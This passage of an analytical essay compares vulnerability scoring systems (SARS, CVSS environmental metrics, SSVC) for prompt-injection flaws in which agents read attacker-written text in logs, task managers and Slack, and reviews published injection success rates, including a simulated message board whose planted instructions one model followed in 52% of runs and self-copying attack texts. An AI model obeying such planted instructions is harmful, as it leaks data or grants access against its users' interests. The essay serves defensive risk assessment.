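SARS = (2×IFR + 1.5×DG + 1.5×AI + 2×BR + 2×CA) / 2.7
```

The researchers chose the weights themselves rather than fitting them to data. The choice matters little here, because using equal weights instead would change no score by more than about 0.7.

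SARS is made for skills, but its questions also fit the portal's two readers. The summariser takes in unchecked text (3), sees internal data (1) and could mislead a team (1), and it gets 0 on the other two dimensions. Its score is 3.5, which is Low. The agent gets 3 on every dimension except blast radius, where it gets 2 because it controls a server that all the portal's users share. Its score is 9.3. The gap between the two scores is more believable than the one AIVSS gives, because SARS does not start from a CVSS score that the reader can only raise.

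### The gap between SARS and CVSS

Hossain and colleagues tested the judge on 78 skills known to be malicious and 22 harmless ones. They report the average CVSS score and the average for each dimension by category, from which the average SARS score follows:

| Category | Mean CVSS 4.0 | Mean SARS | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.65 | 2.11 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.34 | 2.18 |
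| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 6.20 | 2.12 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.67 | 2.10 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.19 | 2.57 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.09 | 2.79 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.11 | 3.27 |
| No issue | 0.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The companion paper, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), argues that CVSS misses how easily an attacker can take over a skill's instructions and how skills become more dangerous in combination. If so, SARS and CVSS scores should differ most where the harm lies in the instructions and only a little where it lies in code. But of the seven harmful categories, the scores differ least for prompt injection, and by almost the same amount for command injection, a familiar code flaw. Most of the difference looks like a general increase of two to three points. SARS also separates the harmful categories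 less than CVSS does, with averages 1.6 points apart instead of 2.7.

The mean of 3.57 for prompt injection is also weak evidence that CVSS rates such attacks too low. Thirteen of the CWE-1427 records compared earlier actually concern prompts and have a version 4.0 score, and they average 6.9. People assigned those scores to flaws in products, while the 3.57 comes from a model scoring malicious add-ons, which CVSS was not designed to rate. The set contains only 19 prompt-injection skills, and the average may include some that scored 0 because the judge recorded no damage.

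The judge's instructions further narrow the range of CVSS scores by fixing the attack vector at Network and the complexity at Low for every skill. The windows-control skill, which lets an agent use the mouse and keyboard of a Windows computer, scored 10.0 under CVSS and 8.0 under SARS. Its vector records active exploitation, which the judge cannot observe because it only reads files.

Of the 1,299 evaluations on the project's public leaderboard up to 24 May 2026, 164 were High or Critical under CVSS, compared with 48 under SARS. Hossain and colleagues explain that a skill needs high values on several dimensions to reach a high SARS score, while severe damage from code can be enough for a high CVSS score.

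Both scores depend heavily on the judge. Mixtral-8x7B flagged the fewest labelled skills as vulnerable (35%), with a mean SARS score of 1.74, and Qwen2.5-32B flagged the most (95%), with a mean of 5.06. The headline accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers report no false alarms among the 22 harmless skills, but they also report a precision of 0.96, which would imply about three false alarms. They recommend combining several judges, which would make the scores more stable, but judges that have the same weaknesses would still miss the same vulnerable skills.

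Hossain and colleagues keep SARS and CVSS separate because a merged number would hide where the two differ. The same objection applies to AIVSS 0.8, whose main result is a single number. AIVSS gives 9.3 to the portal's log when an agent with a shell reads it, and also to a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3 in a program with no agent abilities. The customer should address the first by restricting the agent, while the vendor should address the second by patching the program.

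## Scoring by the organisation that runs the AI reader

A vendor can't see the agents that read its product's data, but the organisation that runs them can. CVSS lets that organisation correct a published score with environmental metrics. SSVC, a decision tree, uses some of the same facts to recommend an action instead of producing a score. Both depend on somebody knowing which agents read which data, and neither accounts well for the chance that a particular model will obey planted text.

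### How the environmental metrics work

CVSS has two sets of environmental metrics. The modified base metrics replace the vendor's values with the customer's own, and their names begin with M, so MUI replaces UI. The security requirements record how much the organisation depends on a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability (CR, IR and AR). In version 3.1, a High requirement multiplies the weight of the matching damage value by 1.5, Medium leaves it alone and Low halves it. For unchanged scope, and without adjustments for the state of exploits and fixes, the equations are:

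```
MISS           = min( 1 − (1 − CR × MC) × (1 − IR × MI) × (1 − AR × MA), 0.915 )
Exploitability = 8.22 × MAV × MAC × MPR × MUI
Score          = Roundup( min( 6.42 × MISS + Exploitability, 10 ) )

If MISS is 0, the score is 0.
```

If the customer leaves a modified metric unset, the vendor's value stays in force.

In January 2026, FIRST published its guide for organisations that use other people's scores. Its running example is a flaw in a network device that gives an attacker full control and scores 9.3 under version 4.0. If a firewall keeps remote attackers from reaching the device, the customer can change the attack vector to Adjacent, which lowers the score to 8.7. If an intrusion prevention system also recognises the attack, the customer can change attack complexity to High, which lowers the score to 7.7. FIRST recommends checking that a control works before counting it, and suggests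 that a manager might sign off the change.

The guide also lists the facts about a system that are most useful for rescoring, such as whether it sits behind a proxy, encrypts its data or runs only approved programs. The list doesn't include which other programs read the system's data, although some of the controls have close equivalents for agents. FIRST would let a company raise user interaction from Passive to Active if a user must ask permission before running an unsigned script, and an agent that asks before each command works in much the same way. A read-only container limits what an attacker can change, whether they got in through a network flaw or a sentence in a task list.

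### Four teams with the same flaw

Vikunja, the task manager that passes project titles and tasks to a developer's coding agent, has a flaw with a published version 3.1 score of 3.7. Suppose four teams in one company use Vikunja:

- The design team has no agent that reads it.
- The documentation team has an agent that asks before it runs a command.
- The app team's agent runs commands without asking, but only after a developer has started it.
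- The release team's agent also runs commands without asking, and a timer starts it every night.

Each team keeps the published values for attack vector (Network), attack complexity (High), privileges required (Low) and scope (Unchanged), and treats all three security requirements as Medium.

| Team | Changed metrics | Score | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | MC:N/MI:N/MA:N | 0.0 | None |
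| Documentation | None | 3.7 | Low |
| App | MC:H/MI:H/MA:H | 7.1 | High |
| Release | MUI:N/MC:H/MI:H/MA:H | 7.5 | High |

The arithmetic is short:

```
Exploitability, a developer starts the agent:  8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 1.18
Exploitability, a timer starts the agent:      8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62

Documentation:  6.42 × 0.392 + 1.18 = 2.51 + 1.18 = 3.69, rounded up to 3.7
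App:            6.42 × 0.915 + 1.18 = 5.87 + 1.18 = 7.05, rounded up to 7.1
Release:        6.42 × 0.915 + 1.62 = 5.87 + 1.62 = 7.49, rounded up to 7.5
```

Almost all of the difference comes from the damage values, which depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, similarly considers an AI browser low-risk if it can only summarise pages, but considers an agent a high-impact target if it can send email, run terminal commands or make payments (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*).

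The increase from 7.1 to 7.5 looks too small. When the agent runs at night, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer, and nobody is watching the screen. The CVSS score reflects only the first of these advantages.

The documentation team's score of 3.7 is accurate only if its writers read what they approve. If they habitually click "yes", the team's risk is closer to the app team's than its score indicates. Version 3.1 can't record the approval step under user interaction, because that value is already Required, so the team can account for the step only by keeping its damage ratings Low.

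The teams could reasonably make two other changes. The coding agent may reach cloud accounts and code repositories with their own access rules, which would justify changed scope. That would raise the app team's score to 8.1 and the release team's to 8.6. The base equation would give 8.0 and 8.5, because it differs slightly from the environmental equation for changed scope. An app team that runs its agent on a disposable test machine could instead lower its score to 5.3 by setting all three security requirements to Low. Setting them all to High would have no effect, because three High damage values already bring MISS to its ceiling.

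The worked examples in FIRST's guide all start from 9.3 and go down, as they should if the published score is a worst case. For Vikunja, two of the four teams have to raise the score, which suggests that the published one was never a worst case. Analysts are also less likely to make an upward correction. A busy analyst has a reason to look closely at a 9.3 that might be a false alarm, but few will open a record rated Low to see whether it should be High.

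### SSVC: a decision instead of a number

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University created Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in collaboration with CISA. An analyst answers a few questions, and the answers lead through a tree to an action. There are different trees for software suppliers, for organisations that install software and for coordinators such as CISA. CISA's tree has four questions:

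| Question | Possible answers | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation: are attackers using the flaw? | None, public proof of concept, active | CISA, publicly |
| Automatable: can an attacker reliably automate everything from finding targets to exploiting them? | No, yes | CISA, publicly |
| Technical impact: how much control does the attacker gain over the flawed software? | Partial, total | CISA, publicly |
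| Mission and well-being: how badly would an attack affect essential work and the public? | Low, medium, high | Each organisation |

The tree has four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

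CISA adds its three answers to CVE records. The copies that CIRCL republishes show, for example, that CISA gave the flaws in REMS and DeepSeek-Reasonix the same answers: a proof of concept is public, exploitation isn't automatable, and the impact is partial. With those answers, the highest-priority decision an organisation can reach is Track*, even if it can't function without the product.

The documentation and release teams give the same answers in the tree except on mission and well-being. Vikunja's record lists no exploit, so the answer on exploitation is None. The attacker needs write access to a project, which is hard to get in many companies at once, so the flaw isn't automatable. CISA rated the technical impact Partial. The documentation team could carry on without its agent for a week, so it rates mission and well-being Low. The release team ships the company's product, so it rates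 mission and well-being High.

Technical impact is hard to score because SSVC measures it by the attacker's control over the software that contains the flaw. Vikunja's component only copies text into a prompt, so on a strict reading CISA's Partial is right for every team, however powerful the agent. The release team might still answer Total, because the attacker ends up in control of the machine on which the component runs. SSVC was meant to avoid the weaknesses of CVSS, but scorers here again have to decide where one system ends and another begins.

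| Exploitation | Documentation team | Release team, impact Partial | Release team, impact Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | Track | Attend | Act |

As long as nobody has published an exploit, the two teams get nearly the same advice, although their CVSS scores are 3.8 points apart. SSVC gives a lot of weight to what attackers are doing. This suits memory errors, which may take weeks of skilled work to exploit, better than prompt injection, where the exploit may be a single sentence that an attacker can write in a minute and no researcher would bother to publish.

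The answer on automation could also change. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's testers found self-copying attack texts. In simulated environments, a misled agent pursued the attacker's goal and also copied the instructions into its emails, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read them. If a hijacked coding agent could write the same text into the tasks of other Vikunja projects, the answer on automation would arguably be Yes. The release team's decision would then be Attend even without a known exploit, whichever value it chose for technical impact.

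One practical advantage of SSVC over a base score is that CISA's three answers are visibly incomplete, so an organisation that uses them has to ask what the flaw would do to its own work. An organisation could more easily mistake a base score of 3.7 for a complete assessment.

### How often different models obey the same text

All of these results assume that the agent obeys. How often it does depends heavily on the model.

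OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI model that it trained to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the indirect tests as hiding malicious instructions in third-party content that an agent takes in, and reports the share of attacks that the model resists. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results for the previous generation. The latest round is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of 7 October, for which Cross gives resistance scores of 97.13% and 95.80%. Turned into success rates for the attacker, the figures are:

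| Model | Published in 2026 | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October | 4.20% |

Attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra about one-eighteenth as often as against GPT-5.6 Sol. But a newer model isn't always safer. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-6 Luna than against GPT-5.6 Luna, so a customer that upgraded from one to the other might have made its agent slightly easier to mislead. GPT-Red's attacks may also have become stronger by October, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

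The low rates probably make the models look more resistant than they are, because the models were trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same system used to test them. OpenAI used GPT-Red to produce training examples for GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks as a result, and it continued the method with GPT-6 Astra.

An outside test gave much higher figures. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer. OpenAI reports that an attacker succeeded at least once within 15 attempts in an estimated 27.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about three times GPT-6 Astra's, compared with 18 times in OpenAI's own test. Part of the change comes from counting up to 15 attempts instead of one.

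Another experiment by OpenAI comes closer to the Vikunja flaw. The researchers gave an agent a browsing task in a closed environment that contained a simulated message board. The board held instructions that appeared to have been left for other agents, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Both models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, almost always found the board. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this kind of failure, so 52% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. But both models saw the same board and text, so a carrier flaw that gave a stranger access to such a board would have been serious if GPT-5.6 Sol read it and close to harmless if GPT-6 Astra did.

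The product built around the model also matters. OpenAI tested "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and handle email and other recurring work. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email in response to the agent's behaviour, and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts. Human testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures, and OpenAI reduced them by changing the rules on when an agent must ask its user.

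The email result is strong, but less conclusive than 16,600 independent failed attacks would be. All the emails in a run went to the same agent, which could become suspicious after the first few. If the sample is really the 100 runs, seeing no successful attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per run.

### Comparing models from different makers

Fewer tests cover several makers' products. In Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, the testers had twelve consumer assistants fetch a live page containing hidden instructions, and checked what they did using server logs rather than the assistants' own accounts. One assistant obeyed and three warned the user. One result per assistant is too few to estimate success rates, but the test resembles the situation of a carrier's vendor, because the same text reached many AI readers and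 the outcomes differed.

The competition described earlier in connection with OpenClaw offers much more data. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable of its 13 models as against the most resistant. Gray Swan designed the competition with British and American government institutes and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Comparing models fairly is hard, even when every model is given the same text, because a text is usually written with some model in mind. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports large barriers to transferring attacks between open-source and frontier models. A model that ignores a text that fooled another model may still be vulnerable to a different text.

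The alternative is to let the attacker adapt to each model. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, presents such a method, drawn from a study of 14 models. The method isolates one variable at a time, which matters to a customer deciding whether to replace the model or remove a tool.

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, also writes a fresh text for each target. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan collected 85 realistic sessions from coding agents and personal assistants, some of them in OpenClaw. It replays each session on the model under test, starting where the hostile text enters. That point must be one that any malicious outsider could reasonably reach, with room for text of any length. OpenClaw's log came close to meeting both conditions, but a Slack channel's description fails the second because it is limited to 250 characters.

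The report nevertheless advises caution in comparing models. A model may behave oddly when it continues a session that another model began. Shade also trained against Anthropic's Claude models, so it may be best at exploiting their weaknesses. A higher rate for Claude could therefore reflect Shade's training more than any greater vulnerability in Claude.

A rate of zero can also mean that the attacks were weak. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company describes it as the only known benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding such attacks, but its claim fits the general experience that resistant models fail when attackers try harder.

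An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic released in February 2026 for one kind of agent. A single attack without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. Evidently, some situations resist almost any number of attempts while others give way quickly, a difference that can't be seen in a single average.

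### No metric for a success rate

CVSS has no field for an exploit's success rate, such as 0.21% or 3.77%. Even the threat metric in version 4.0 records only whether exploits exist, not how often they work.

Attack complexity comes closest to capturing how well a team's model resists attack. FIRST's guide links the customer's version of the metric to mitigations that make exploitation unreliable, which would seem to include a resistant model. But the metric has only two values, Low and High, and FIRST doesn't say what success rate separates them. Vikunja's published complexity is already High, so a team with a very resistant model can't use the metric to show it. A team with a weak model could change the value to Low, which would raise the app team's score from 7.1 to 8.0 and the release team's from 7.5 to 8.8.

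The other candidate metric is attack requirements. FIRST's example is a build server that runs only while software is being built, so an attacker can't attack it at any time they choose. An agent that reads a log once a day resembles that server more closely than an agent with a resistant model does. Using both metrics gains little. In FIRST's running example, the score is 7.7 after the change to attack complexity and stays at 7.7 after a change to attack requirements.

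The score and the portal's CVE record therefore stay the same when the model changes. Suppose the portal's log contains one planted sentence and an agent reads it every day for 30 days. If each reading had an independent chance of success equal to the rate in OpenAI's own tests, the attacker would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-5.6 Sol and a 6% chance against GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's figures show that repeated attempts aren't independent, so neither percentage is a forecast. The difference is still large, and a company could switch from one model to the other by changing a single setting. If its agent is a hosted service, the provider could make the switch without the company noticing.

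One can object that a success rate belongs to risk, while CVSS measures only severity. A flaw that gives an attacker control of the server is severe even if the attack rarely works. This objection is a good reason to keep the model's resistance out of the damage values, where some CNAs seem to have included it. It is a weaker reason to ignore resistance altogether, because the score already includes attack complexity, which partly reflects whether an attack works reliably.

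SSVC handles the question a little better. Its definition of Partial technical impact includes attacks that have a low probability of giving total control, provided the attacker can't make enough attempts to make success likely. A stranger who can fill the portal's log with differently worded sentences every day has plenty of attempts, so the impact is Total even if the model nearly always refuses. If the attacker is a colleague who can only edit one Slack description, in full view of the channel, a low success rate would make the impact Partial because the colleague has few attempts.

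A customer should probably set the damage values as if the model will obey, and use the published rates to choose between models. Most of those rates come from the models' makers, and FIRST asks customers to validate a control before they count it. A team that wants to count a model's resistance as a control would have to attack its own agent, with its own tools and data, and repeat the test whenever it changes models.

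### When nobody knows what reads the data

The four Vikunja teams know which agents they use, but many organisations don't. A developer can connect a coding agent to a task manager in a few minutes without telling the security team, and no inventory records an employee pasting a log into a chatbot. FIRST concedes that a typical database of a company's systems is far from complete even for ordinary equipment, though it thinks some data is always better than none. It also warns that keeping these records takes considerable work, and that customers must produce nearly all the information for the environmental metrics themselves.

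FIRST ranks organisations by how much they add to the published score. Those at level one use the base score alone, those at level two add information about exploits, and those at level three add facts about their own systems. Level two is easier to reach because software can read free lists of exploited flaws. But for a carrier flaw, the useful facts are the ones added at level three. Adding only information about exploits would lower the score of a prompt-injection flaw that nobody has exploited, without giving the release team any useful information.

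Vulnerability scanners also tend to supply base scores. FIRST calls these scores correct but of little value for judging the impact on a particular organisation. A company that works through its scanner's list from the highest score down and stops at 7.0 will not reach the Vikunja vulnerability, which scored 3.7.

Part of the missing inventory is relatively easy to build. Agents that use MCP keep a list of the servers they connect to, and a company can collect those lists from its developers' machines. CycloneDX, a software inventory format that OWASP maintains, can describe which services exchange data and whether a connection crosses a trust boundary. Neither would detect an employee using a chatbot, but somebody has usually configured the agents with the most dangerous tools.

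### Stating the condition in the advisory

The vendor can also help by saying when a flaw is dangerous. OpenClaw's maintainers did this when they described the log flaw's impact as limited for anyone who doesn't feed logs to a language model. A customer who reads that knows what to check, but a scanner can't use a condition written in prose.

The CVE record format already has some of the necessary parts. It has a free-text field for the configurations that an attack requires, and the field that labels a score's scenario could distinguish between agents. Vikunja's record could carry two scores, shown here without their vector strings:

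```
"metrics": [
  { "scenarios": [ { "lang": "en",
      "value": "The agent asks before it runs a command" } ],
    "cvssV3_1": { "baseScore": 3.7 } },
  { "scenarios": [ { "lang": "en",
      "value": "The agent runs commands unattended" } ],
    "cvssV3_1": { "baseScore": 7.5 } }
]
```

The scores are machine-readable, but the scenarios are still ordinary sentences. Software could show both to an analyst and couldn't choose between them.

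Other formats can include a condition that software can check, as long as it concerns a named product. CVE records can list one product as vulnerable only in combination with another. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard for machine-readable advisories, can record that one product is installed with another. A supplier can use the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) to declare that a flaw doesn't affect a product and to pick a reason from a fixed list, such as the absence of the vulnerable component. That reason would fit the design team if it had never installed the component that feeds Vikunja's data to agents.

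None of these formats has a standard term for "any agent that can run commands without approval". The condition depends on what the reader can do, so the same coding agent may meet it on one developer's machine and fail it on another. A short shared vocabulary would help a lot if it covered whether an agent reads the affected field, can run commands, can send data out and works unattended. AIVSS already has factors for autonomy and tools, but it turns them into a number instead of a condition that an organisation could check against its inventory.

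Until such a vocabulary exists, the vendor's choice of a single score still matters most to companies that look only at that score. Under FIRST's rule for flaws with several scores, a tool that shows only one should show the highest, so the Vikunja flaw would appear as 7.5. The design team would then spend a few minutes finding out that the flaw doesn't affect it, which is much less harmful than a release team never looking. The same policy would waste far more time if vendors applied it to every program that stores a stranger's text. Vikunja's component is designed to supply data to coding agents, so its developers have good reason to expect that an agent will read it. The portal's vendor has to weigh a real warning for a few customers against a false alarm for all the others.
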